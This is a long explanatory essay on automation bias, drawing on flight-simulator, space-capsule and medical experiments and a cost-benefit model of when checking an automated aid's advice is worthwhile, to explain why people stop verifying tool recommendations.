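# How advisory recommendations from automated tools become default rules

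## Why people stop checking a tool's advice

A decision aid gives a person a recommendation, score, alert or ranking but leaves the decision to them. Pilots, doctors, judges, welfare officers and soldiers all use such tools. Over time the advice often becomes a default rule, meaning a recommendation that people follow unless someone finds a reason, and the time, to depart from it. In an invented example, a licensing official receives about a hundred applications a week, and new software marks each one "grant" or "refuse". In the first week she reads every file before accepting the mark, and she corrects three marks. By the fourth week she reads only the refusals and anything that looks odd. In the tenth week she opens two files and accepts the marks on the rest without reading them. Neither her instructions nor the software's accuracy has changed.

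Psychologists have studied behaviour like hers since the early 1990s, at first mostly in aviation. They disagree about its cause, and some researchers doubt that it is always a fault. AI policy researchers have since taken up the subject. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that over-reliance erodes a user's ability to keep meaningful control of an AI system.

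### The terms

Here, checking means comparing a recommendation with independent information before acting on it. The licensing official checks when she opens the file, but rereading the recommendation or glancing at its confidence score does not count, because the tool produced both. The override rate is the share of recommendations that the human decision-maker changes or rejects. In her first week, it was 3%.

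Automation bias occurs when people rely on automated cues instead of seeking and weighing information themselves, and make errors as a result. A person makes a commission error by following a wrong recommendation even though other available information contradicts it. The official would make one if she granted a licence based on the software's mark when the file contained a revoked safety certificate. She would make an omission error if she missed a problem, such as a forged signature, because the tool did not flag it.

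Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, point out that someone who follows a bad instruction with no contrary information available has made a mistake but has not shown bias. They count contrary information as available only if someone trained for the role could recognise it as contradictory by giving it her full effort. A document that would take her unreasonably long to reach does not meet this standard, even if it is on the same server.

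Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than the situation calls for, and overtrust means trusting a system more than its performance warrants. Both words compare behaviour with a standard that people often don't state. The human-factors researchers Moray and Inagaki objected to "complacency" on similar grounds in 2000. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they write that the word serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

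Organisations also differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Under a consent arrangement the system waits for a person's approval, while under a veto arrangement it acts unless a person stops it. The licensing office uses consent, since an application waits until the official clicks. If the software issued every licence automatically after 24 hours unless she intervened, the office would be using a veto arrangement, and licences would be issued even for applications she had never opened.

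### Saving effort

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied automated cockpits in work with NASA, explained automation bias as a heuristic, a rule of thumb that replaces a fuller weighing of the evidence. In 1998, Mosier and colleagues defined it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, an official deciding whether to grant a licence accepts the on-screen answer in a second instead of reading for several minutes to reach her own.

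This explanation draws on an older idea in social psychology, that people are "cognitive misers" who spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka and her co-authors attribute the habit of not checking to the limits of human information processing, and expressly not to any belief about the authority of computers. The habit is understandable, because automated aids are generally accurate, which is why people install them, and following a rule of thumb that is usually right saves a great deal of work. It causes problems when the aid is wrong and the person no longer makes the checks that would have revealed the error.

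The best evidence for leaving trust out of the explanation is in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA. In one simulated-flight experiment, participants estimated that the aid was roughly 81 to 82% reliable, when it was actually 94% reliable. They still followed an average of about four of its six false directives, even when gauges they knew to be accurate contradicted them. This makes it hard to attribute their errors to overtrust. However, they gave their estimates in a questionnaire at the end of the session, after seeing the aid go wrong, and may have rated it higher while flying.

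Jovchevski and colleagues note that Skitka and her co-authors found some connection between believing that computers are superior and making commission errors, or following wrong advice. The belief strongly predicted these errors in an early study, where participants had all the relevant data at hand. In later work, where participants had to go and get the information, the connection was weak, and attention and effort mattered far more. This suggests that when contrary evidence is already in front of a person, her opinion of the machine determines which she believes. Her opinion matters less if she has to fetch the evidence, because she may never compare the two.

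### Trust, and where attention goes

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had until then mostly treated as separate subjects, and concluded that the two overlap. They describe both as responses "induced by overtrust in the proper function of an automated system" and give attention a central role in both. When an aid performs well, its user trusts it more and shifts her attention to other tasks that seem to need it more. She then monitors the aid less, so she misses its failures, and she looks at less of the information that would contradict its advice.

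Their review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Practice alone did not remove complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. This bias tends to be greater when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis.

People can place a lot of trust in a tool before they have any experience with it. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, participants predicted that an automated aid would far outperform a human assistant. Their trust fell when they saw the aid make mistakes. It rose again when the experimenters explained why such an aid might err, even though they had told participants that the aid made twice as many errors as the participants did. Explaining a tool's errors can evidently reassure people even when they have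 good reason to distrust it.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested how trust and checking change as people use a tool. They expected a self-reinforcing loop in which good advice raises trust and higher trust reduces the effort people put into checking. If nothing bad follows, people learn that the effort was unnecessary and reduce it further. They expected experiencing a failure to drive a stronger loop in the opposite direction.

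The 88 participants were engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an alarm went off and the aid displayed a diagnosis and a repair plan, which it carried out if the student confirmed. The student could check the diagnosis by clicking on the relevant readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. By then, some students had seen five correct diagnoses in a row and others twenty. Half of the students had also seen one wrong diagnosis at the start.

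As predicted, trust rose over the first blocks among students who had seen only correct diagnoses and dropped sharply after a failure. The researchers estimated that it took about twenty correct diagnoses to make up for a single wrong one. Checking, by contrast, did not change significantly during the session in either group. Students who had seen an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed for a full check, and students who had not looked at 92.0%. When the final wrong diagnosis came, 9 of the 44 students without an earlier failure accepted it, compared with 2 of the 44 with one. The number of earlier correct diagnoses made no significant difference, and the raw numbers ran opposite to the theory's prediction. Among students with no early failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did after twenty.

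The experiment only partly supports the story of the licensing official. Good experience raised the students' trust, as it should have, but did not erode their checking over two hours. After one early mistake, they kept checking almost everything long after their trust had begun to recover. Manzey and colleagues caution that a laboratory has to compress into a few hours what takes months or years at work. Their students also knew they were in an experiment and had just been trained in how to check. The official found three mistakes in her first week, so on these results we would expect her to have kept reading. The experiment could not show whether the effect of an early mistake lasts ten weeks while a queue of files builds up.

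Eleven students accepted the final wrong diagnosis. The researchers stopped the simulation at once and asked them what they had seen. Six had not looked at every reading. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three said that a flow of nitrogen was at its standard level, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the screen had shown it much lower. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, and he could give no clear reason.

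An earlier experiment in the same paper supports this conclusion. Of 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the necessary readings. Students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on a reading that did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no more time on that reading than on any other. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Skipping work does not easily explain the errors of students who opened every necessary reading, and a log of which files an official opened would not reveal this kind of failure.

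Automation bias can occur without a heavy workload, although Parasuraman and Manzey tie complacency to situations in which manual work competes with the automated task for attention. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues (2017) varied task complexity and the number of interruptions in a simulated prescribing system. They expected both to affect errors, but neither did. A review by Lyell and Coiera from the same year also found automation bias in people who had only one task.

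### Evidence unread and evidence overruled

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias by how a person treats contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, she follows the tool's advice without consulting that evidence, whereas in strong automation bias she consults it and follows the advice anyway. They think the moral fault in weak bias, when the job is high-stakes, is negligence, a failure to take the care that the role demands. In strong bias they think it is deference, meaning that she treats another's judgement as more credible than her own simply because of its source.

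Their example of the weak form is the prescribing experiment, which tested 120 final-year medical students. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with working without an aid. Students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information they could have used to check the advice.

Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the strong form of automation bias with a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with an AI estimate. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the pathologist dropped their independent assessment for the AI's. The change improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38 cases, about 7% of assisted estimates, as automation bias.

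An anonymous reviewer of their paper objected that a pathologist who is unsure of her own estimate, and who has seen the AI do well before, may be acting sensibly when she defers to it. The experiment did not control for confidence. Excluding everyone who deferred out of self-doubt would leave only people who were sure the AI was wrong and followed its advice anyway, and a sceptic may wonder whether there were any.

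The authors reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do, regardless of how sure the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that a small-business applicant is probably creditworthy. The AI scoring system rates the applicant a high risk. The officer knows that its training data include too few people with irregular gig-economy incomes, like this applicant, but he defers to the score anyway because the system has generally served him well. His lack of confidence does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to distrust the score.

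That reply works for the loan officer but less well for the pathologists, because we know of no such reason in their case. A person who rationally follows an aid that is right 95 times in 100 will be wrong the other five times, and nobody should call those errors bias afterwards. Overtrust shows up only across many cases, when following the aid does worse than the alternative, and a fair coin would quite often produce a split like 38 to 29. Klingbeil and colleagues reported better evidence in 2024, from a trust game in which participants studied another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% chose to cooperate when they received no advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect. It is hard to see how a calculation about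 accuracy would justify that difference.

It is still unclear how common the strong form is outside such games. Of the 11 students in the space-capsule experiment who followed bad advice, one fits the strong form and six fit the weak form. The other four fit neither very well, because they looked at the evidence but didn't take it in.

### When a check is worth making

Leaving the file unread may be a reasonable way to save time and attention rather than a lapse. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention among several tasks in a flight simulation and compares it with what people did. Users of highly reliable automation at first monitored less efficiently than the model recommends but improved with time, which the paper interprets as inconsistent with complacency. Similarly, the space-capsule students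 gradually stopped checking readings that were merely useful but kept checking nearly all the readings they needed for the diagnosis. Jovchevski and colleagues, though worried about deference, accept that it can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people at something they cannot verify or would need unreasonably long to verify.

A little arithmetic shows when skipping a check makes sense. Let e be the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check catches wrong advice, and f the chance that a check overturns good advice. Let L be the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of the check. If the official accepts the advice unread, her expected loss is e·L. If she checks, she still misses some wrong advice, at an expected cost of e(1−d)L, and she spoils some good advice, at an expected cost of (1−e)f·L. She also pays c. Subtract one total from the other, and a check pays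 if

L[e·d − (1−e)·f] > c

The left side is the benefit of checking. Suppose a wrong decision takes 60 minutes to correct and a check takes 2 minutes.

| Chance advice is wrong (e) | Chance a check catches it (d) | Chance a check overturns good advice (f) | Gain in minutes | Worth 2 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 0 | 2.1 | Yes |
| 2% | 70% | 0 | 0.84 | No |
| 5% | 70% | 2% | 0.96 | No |
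| 2% | 70% | 2% | −0.34 | No |

In the top row, checking saves a net six seconds. If the official never overturns a good recommendation (f = 0), a check is worth making only when the advice is wrong at least 4.8% of the time. Cutting the tool's error rate from 5% to 2% therefore makes careful reading a waste of time by this measure. If the official overturns one good recommendation in fifty, the threshold rises to 7.4%, because good recommendations far outnumber bad ones and even rare mistakes with them add up. In the bottom row, checking would do harm even if it took no time. People sometimes reject an aid that outperforms them, especially after they have seen it err, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion.

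The formula resembles the criterion in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, which uses the probabilities of misses and false alarms, how bad each outcome would be, and the prior chance of a failure to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It simplifies heavily. It assumes that the official knows e and that every recommendation is equally likely to be wrong, though in practice some files look odd and deserve a check more than others. It also treats wrongly granting a licence as being as bad as wrongly refusing one, and assumes that the official always makes the right decision once she spots bad advice. It measures everything in minutes, which is tolerable for paperwork but inadequate where a mistake can injure someone. If L is large enough, almost any check is worthwhile, provided that the person checking is more likely to correct the decision than to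 make it worse.

The calculation also treats d as fixed, but the space-capsule experiments suggest that it is not. Someone who reads the file without paying attention still spends the full two minutes but is much less likely to catch anything. If d falls from 70% to 50%, the gain in the top row falls from 2.1 minutes to 1.5, which is less than the time the check takes. So an official whose attention has drifted may be right that her checks are useless, though the remedy might be to check more carefully.

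The burden of checking, c, depends partly on how the organisation arranges the work. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues compared three aids that all gave the same diagnosis. Students whose aid also carried out the repair once they consented accepted the diagnosis sooner than the others, and on the most complicated faults they skipped more of the steps needed for a full check. In a study by Lorenz and colleagues ten years earlier, on nearly the same task, the most automated aid carried out the repair unless the user vetoed it, and its users spent more time checking than users of a less automated aid. This was possibly because the veto aid waited a fixed interval before acting. Agreeing quickly could not speed up the repair, so users could spend the interval checking. When an aid waits for consent, every minute spent reading delays the repair. The studies also differed in time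 pressure and practice, which makes the comparison less certain, and Manzey and colleagues do not claim that veto is safer in general. A veto arrangement with a short interval and a long queue would leave users no free time for checking.

Screen design can also matter. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work by Heudel and colleagues, who found that automation bias is more pronounced under time pressure, in ambiguous or rare cases, and where the interface encourages acceptance by default and requires no justification. If users can accept a recommendation with one click but must write an explanation to reject it, disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing, whether or not the designer intended that.

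### More advice than time

Even people who want to check a tool's advice, and have good reason to, may be unable to because of overload. Overload means that more recommendations arrive than anyone can properly check in the time available. Suppose an official receives 300 recommendations in a 480-minute working day, and a proper check takes 8 minutes. She can check 60 of them, or 20%, if she does nothing else. Checking them all would take 2,400 minutes, or five working days. If she divides her day equally among them, each recommendation gets 96 seconds.

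The formula doesn't help when there isn't time for every worthwhile check. Suppose a wrong decision wastes 600 minutes instead of 60. If 5% of the advice is wrong, and checking catches 70% of the errors without spoiling any good advice, each check saves 21 minutes on average and takes 8. All 300 checks are then worth making, but she has time for only 60. If she picks those at random, she can expect to catch about two of the 15 wrong recommendations on an ordinary day, and the rest go through under the name of human review. She could do better by picking the files most likely to be wrong, if she had some independent way to identify them. If she relies on the tool's own ranking, she will overlook the same errors it does.

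When an official has no time to check 240 of the recommendations she receives, those recommendations become the decisions, whatever her job description says. The tool's advice has become a default rule that she signs, though she has been neither lazy nor credulous. For this reason, Jovchevski and colleagues do not count cases of unreasonable workload as automation bias, and they dispute that label for the reported use of AI-generated target lists in Gaza. Training in critical thinking might help a person who trusts too much, but it does not give an overloaded official more time. An organisation that sets the rate at which advice arrives has already largely determined how much of it people will check.

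### How unchecked advice comes to look reliable

To use the formula, the official needs an estimate of e, but her own behaviour distorts it. Suppose that 5 of her hundred weekly applications carry a wrong recommendation and that a check catches 70% of them. She finds three or four mistakes a week if she reads every file, but only one in about fourteen weeks if she reads two files a week. If she judges the software by the mistakes she notices, its error rate appears to have fallen from 3.5% to less than 0.1%, even though the software has not changed. At that rate checking is pointless, so she checks even less and sees even fewer mistakes. This is the self-amplifying loop that Manzey and colleagues had in mind. It can start without any misplaced faith in machines, as long as she counts only the errors she happens to see.

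A careful official would divide the number of mistakes she finds by the number of files she opened. That removes most of the distortion but leaves her with very little information. If she opens two files a week, she makes twenty checks in ten weeks, and about half the time twenty checks would turn up no mistakes. Other people may tell her about some of the errors she missed, but those are a poor sample because applicants who were wrongly given a licence have no reason to complain.

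The override rate misleads her managers in the same way. Suppose she catches 70% of the errors in the recommendations she checks and never overrides a correct one. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time and she checks everything, she overrides 0.7% of recommendations. She also overrides 0.7% if the tool is wrong 5% of the time and she checks a random fifth of its output. But she accepts about 4 wrong recommendations in every hundred in the second case, and fewer than one in the first. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check a sample of the recommendations she accepted.

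Such a sample has a value that the formula leaves out, because the formula counts only the loss that a check prevents in the file at hand. *Dynamic Monitoring (2026)* presents an economic model of a supervisor whose only data about an agent come from inspections. A supervisor who considers only the immediate return gets no value from the accumulated records. One who also inspects to learn stays more vigilant, and in the model this lowers the rate of rule-breaking because the agent knows that inspections will continue. The licensing office can't deter errors this way, since software does not behave better because someone may inspect it, but the office can still learn from its checks. Opening some files at random can be worthwhile even when no single check justifies the two minutes it takes, because otherwise nobody will know when e has gone up.

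The official's estimate of L can also be distorted, because the loss often falls on someone else. The applicant loses a livelihood, or the public gets an unsafe contractor, while the official spends two minutes of her own time reading. If she bears a tenth of the 60-minute loss, her gain in the top row of the table falls from 2.1 minutes to about 13 seconds. She can be well informed and unbiased and still skip a check that would be worth making if everyone's losses were counted.

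People may also be penalised for departing from the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think that tools for predicting reoffending were especially reliable but preferred to use them because they reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. They also cite an account of doctors who work with NarxCare, a system for monitoring prescriptions. A doctor who prescribes outside its recommendations risks being flagged as an "overprescriber", which would damage her reputation and could lose her her licence. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute this behaviour to institutional incentives rather than automation bias, since the person may not trust the tool much. Such incentives strongly discourage checking. Suppose the licensing official bears a tenth of the loss when she follows wrong advice, because the software shares the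 blame, but all of it when she overturns good advice, because that was her own decision. If she overturns one good recommendation in fifty, she is better off not reading the file, even if reading it takes no time.

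## Flight simulator experiments of the 1990s

Research on automation bias grew partly out of an attempt to improve pilots' checklists. Around 1990, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center built electronic versions of the checklists that airline crews use on every flight. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared two designs with ordinary paper. One required the crew to acknowledge each item as they completed it, while the other sensed which items the crew had completed and marked them off automatically.

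Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, reported how crews responded to a simulated engine emergency. The automated system indicated that one engine was badly damaged, while the traditional gauges suggested that the problem was in the other. According to Aviation Today, 75% of the crews with the self-sensing checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist.

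The percentages probably come from very few crews. Degani and Palmer tested twelve crews from one airline. If the engine figures come from the same twelve, split evenly between the three checklists, three of the four crews using the automatic version made the mistake, compared with one of the four using paper. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction about one time in four.

The simulation also compared crews who worked from memory with crews who read the checklist. Mosier and colleagues concluded that working from memory, like relying on an automatic checklist, discourages pilots from gathering information. Trust in computers cannot explain the effect of working from memory. A pilot who has memorised the steps already has the next one in mind, so has less reason to look at the engine instruments.

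Airline pilots made a similar mistake in later trials, on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers programmed the alerting system to announce a nonexistent engine fire. They had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of fire. Aviation Today reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

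### The same events with and without an aid

Someone who overlooks a gauge while an aid is running might have overlooked it anyway, so none of this shows that automation makes people less watchful. Skitka tested whether it does by giving 80 students the same simulated flights and providing half of the students with an aid. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. A neglected gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. The flights lasted a little over an hour in total and contained 100 events that called for a response.

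The aid displayed notices of events on the screen, with instructions for the student. It was right about 88 of the 100 events. For another six it displayed nothing, which gave the student a chance to make an omission error, and for the last six it displayed an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters warned the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the other instruments were always accurate. When asked afterwards, all of them remembered that the other instruments were accurate.

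The table shows the average number of correct responses. Some entries come from subtracting the published averages from one another.

| Type of event | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gives the right prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid gives no prompt | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gives a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

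Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, while unaided students missed 0.18. Skitka's report gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six works out to 59%. The lower figure is correct, since it fits the overall total and matches the 41% error rate in Aviation Today's account of the version published in 1999. The 65% may have been copied by mistake from the result for the other type of error, since the students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

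Even so, the aided students did better overall. They gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about 6 on the twelve where the aid failed. If their behavior had stayed the same and all errors were equally serious, the aid would have been worth having until it failed on roughly one event in five. In a real cockpit, however, shutting down a working engine is far worse than missing a routine radio call.

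A student who followed every message and ignored everything else would have scored 88. The aided students averaged 88.67, almost no better than the aid could have done alone. They caught some of the aid's failures but missed about five events that it had announced correctly.

The students underrated the aid's reliability, which is evidence against overtrust as an explanation for these averages. It doesn't explain why some students made more errors than others. Skitka writes that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the accompanying table appears to show the opposite. In the table, students who thought the aid had failed more often made fewer errors. For wrong directives, the correlation was −0.44, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one.

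This looks like evidence for overtrust, but following the aid could also have led students to rate it more highly. Students who checked the gauges and caught a wrong directive had seen the aid fail, while those who obeyed without checking may not have noticed anything wrong. Commission errors correlated most strongly (0.66) with agreement with statements that the aid had let the student "off-load responsibility" for the task. Students also answered those questions after the flights, and may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

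The results also count somewhat against the idea that an aid frees attention for other work. The aided students tracked the moving target no better than the unaided ones, found the session just as difficult, and reported just as much effort. However, the effort questions asked only whether they had tried to respond faster and track better, so a student could have stopped looking at the gauges and still truthfully reported working hard.

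### Failing to look, or looking and disbelieving

The simulator did not record where the students looked, so it was unclear whether a student who followed a wrong directive had never looked at the gauge or had read it and believed the aid instead. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by showing people both the gauge reading and the aid's directive and asking them to choose.

In the first of three written studies, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student chose between the computer's answer and the gauges' answer 18 times, and each time the experimenters told them how reliable both sources were and the distance to the nearest airport. Choosing the computer scored +1 and choosing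 the gauges scored −1. Because the reliability figures balanced out over the 18 choices, a student who paid no attention to the source would average zero.

The students generally went with whichever source was more reliable and showed no significant preference when the two were equal. The group averaged 0.01, and similar studies about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor averaged −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people do not discount the gauges once they have the readings in front of them, and that commission errors in the simulator happened because people had not looked at the gauges.

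An average score of zero can also result from people leaning in opposite directions. In the aircraft study, individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which suggests that one group favoured the gauges and another the computer. Personality traits explained little of this difference. Following the computer correlated weakly with closed-mindedness in the first study, intolerance of ambiguity in the second and a preference for order in the third. Since the studies tested many traits and none correlated in more than one study, these results may be due to chance.

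The car and reactor studies suggested another possible cause of commission errors. When either the computer or the gauges indicated a need for action and the other implied that nothing was wrong, students tended to side with the source that indicated a need for action. They were more willing to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood than in a dangerous one, and more willing to shut down the reactor if a leak could harm people nearby. Automated aids usually prompt action, whereas a normal gauge reading implies that none is needed. Some of the students who obeyed wrong directives in the simulator may therefore have done so because they preferred acting to waiting.

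The written studies also removed most of what makes checking difficult. Students did not have to find the gauges, keep a target centred or judge how reliable each source was. The results show that most people can weigh conflicting evidence sensibly when someone lays it out for them, but not what people do with a reading they have found themselves.

Manzey and colleagues came closer to observing this in their space-capsule experiments in Berlin, which raised the possibility of looking without seeing, in addition to not looking and disbelieving. In the first experiment, 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted its one wrong diagnosis. The fault itself was not hard to recognise, since 13 of the 14 students who worked on it without an aid identified it correctly.

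Poor memory is an unlikely explanation for why some students in the second experiment could not report the readings they had just looked at. Among the 77 students who rejected the final wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked. However, the students who looked at readings without taking them in were very few to base a theory on.

Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 eye-tracking study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, in which professional pilots misunderstood what the flight computer was doing even after looking at the display that showed it. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, airline pilots who described their decisions afterwards tended to "remember" warning signs that they would have expected but that had not been there. Pilots may therefore give investigators sincere, detailed but wrong answers about whether they checked.

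### Attempts to restore checking

People may miss things because they fail to look, so Skitka tested whether adding a second person would help. Of the 144 students in the experiment, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" steered and pressed the buttons, while the "co-pilot" helped watch the instruments. The co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which replaced the navigation and radio work a real co-pilot would do.

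Earlier research gave reasons to expect either result. People often do a familiar task better in company, but they also tend to put in less effort when they share responsibility for it, which psychologists call social loafing. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

The pairs did no better than the students working alone. Across the whole experiment, participants on average missed 1.85 of the six unprompted events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. If two people each independently missed 31% of unprompted events, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time, so the pair should overlook about 0.6 of the six. The experiment was very probably large enough to detect an improvement of that size, though it could have missed a small one.

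The two people in a pair were evidently not independent, because both used the same aid, and when it displayed nothing, neither had a prompt to look. Having to do sums may also have hampered the co-pilot, so a second person with no other work might do better. In a companion NASA study, two-pilot crews in a more realistic simulator made the same kinds of error, but the study had no solo pilots for comparison.

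The student experiment also tested three forms of instruction. Some students were told they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and others were told they must. A third group was also told they must check, and was taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Separately, half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

The word "Verify" made no difference. It appeared beside both right and wrong directives, so students could not use it to tell when a check would be useful. Students who were free to check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives, and students ordered to check followed 3.31. With about 32 crews in each group, that difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the order may have had a modest effect that the experiment could not detect.

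Students in the third group, who had heard an explanation of the errors, followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives, about a third fewer than students who had only heard that they could check. They still obeyed 43% of the directives that their instruments contradicted, and they missed as many unprompted events as the other groups. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported this pattern again when they published the study in 2000.

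A likely reason for the difference is that a directive gives people a specific moment to check. Someone who has just learned about commission errors can remember the lesson whenever a message appears. Avoiding omission errors means scanning the instruments continually, even with no sign of a problem on the screen, and one lesson may not sustain that for long. The students flew soon after their training, so the experiment doesn't show whether even the improvement in commission errors would last a month. When Aviation Today asked Skitka for a remedy, she said there were no quick and easy answers, but suggested that the most immediate step was to point out the potential errors in training.

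Holding people accountable had mixed results. In the 1998 experiment with airline pilots, making some of them answer for their performance made no significant difference to how well they did. Mosier and colleagues then compared the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and they had not assigned the feeling of accountability, which may simply be more common among careful pilots. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by the same research group, reported fewer errors among students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The pilots may have responded differently from the students because professionals already feel as accountable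 as an experimenter can make them.

The most promising result came from letting people see the aid fail. Manzey and colleagues warned all their students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses, but in the second experiment the students who had also met a wrong diagnosis at the start were much less likely than the others to accept the final wrong one. An earlier experiment by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey had found that people who never saw the aid fail during training checked it less carefully. The Berlin researchers therefore suggest including such failures in users' training. Eleven errors in all is a small basis for a training programme, but the effect is consistent with the earlier work.

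It is puzzling, then, that Skitka's students kept obeying wrong directives after the aid had already given several. One difference is that students in the space capsule experiment could see their mistakes, because the fault remained and the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair. Skitka's students received feedback during practice, but the report mentions none during the flights, so a student who obeyed a wrong directive without looking could easily have not noticed the error. If that explains the puzzle, a failure during training will help only when the trainee finds out about it.

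### From the laboratory to the cockpit

Most of these participants were students earning course credit or a fee, and their mistakes endangered no one. Pilots have more reason to be careful, and more practice at it. But the student experiments packed twelve failures into little more than an hour, while a pilot may go months without seeing a serious false alert, and so gets far fewer reminders to check. These differences would have opposite effects on checking, and the experiments cannot show which matters more. Each person also faced only a handful of failures, one or two in the Berlin experiments, so the results are better evidence about groups than about how reliably any one person checks.

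Evidence from professional pilots suggests that the problem is not confined to students. Besides the false engine fire, Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used aids to deal with icing. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require different responses. One aid identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong the pilots did worse than with no aid, mostly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended an action.

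In the first Berlin experiment, by contrast, students accepted the wrong diagnosis about equally often whether the aid only named the fault, also recommended a repair, or carried out the repair as well. Each version had only 14 users, too few to rule out a real difference. When the students later had to work without any aid, those who had used the most automated version had become slightly worse at keeping the capsule's oxygen at the right level by hand, while those who had used the other two had improved. A person who rejects an aid's advice may have to do the job unaided, and this result suggests that the most automated aids leave their users least prepared to do so.

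It is less certain how far these findings apply to newer tools. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and described research on automation bias in modern AI-driven workplaces as still limited. The simulator experiments also gave people an advantage they rarely have at work. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always right, so anyone who checked a gauge knew to follow it when the aid disagreed. Pilots have no such guarantee, because gauges and sensors also fail, and sometimes the automated warning is correct.

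## Doctors with advice on the screen, under time pressure

Medicine is a good place to test whether a heavy workload turns advice into a rule. Researchers have given doctors and medical students tasks from their own work, with and without advice, and varied the pressure on them. Earlier experiments on time pressure had conflicting results. Rice and colleagues found in 2008 that people in a hurry depended more on an automated aid, while Rieger and Manzey found in 2022 that they relied on it less. The usual expectation is that pressure makes people follow advice more, and a brief from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, links cognitive overload to errors and to "default thinking" in place of conscious analysis.

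### Ten seconds for each image

In an experiment on time pressure, pathologists sometimes dropped their own estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in a sample and used an AI's instead. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) report the experiment in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. Laboratories need to know this percentage because genetic tests on a tumour work only if the sample contains enough of its DNA. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist mistakenly judges that a sample meets this minimum, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Pathologists normally make the estimate quickly and by eye, and they often disagree.

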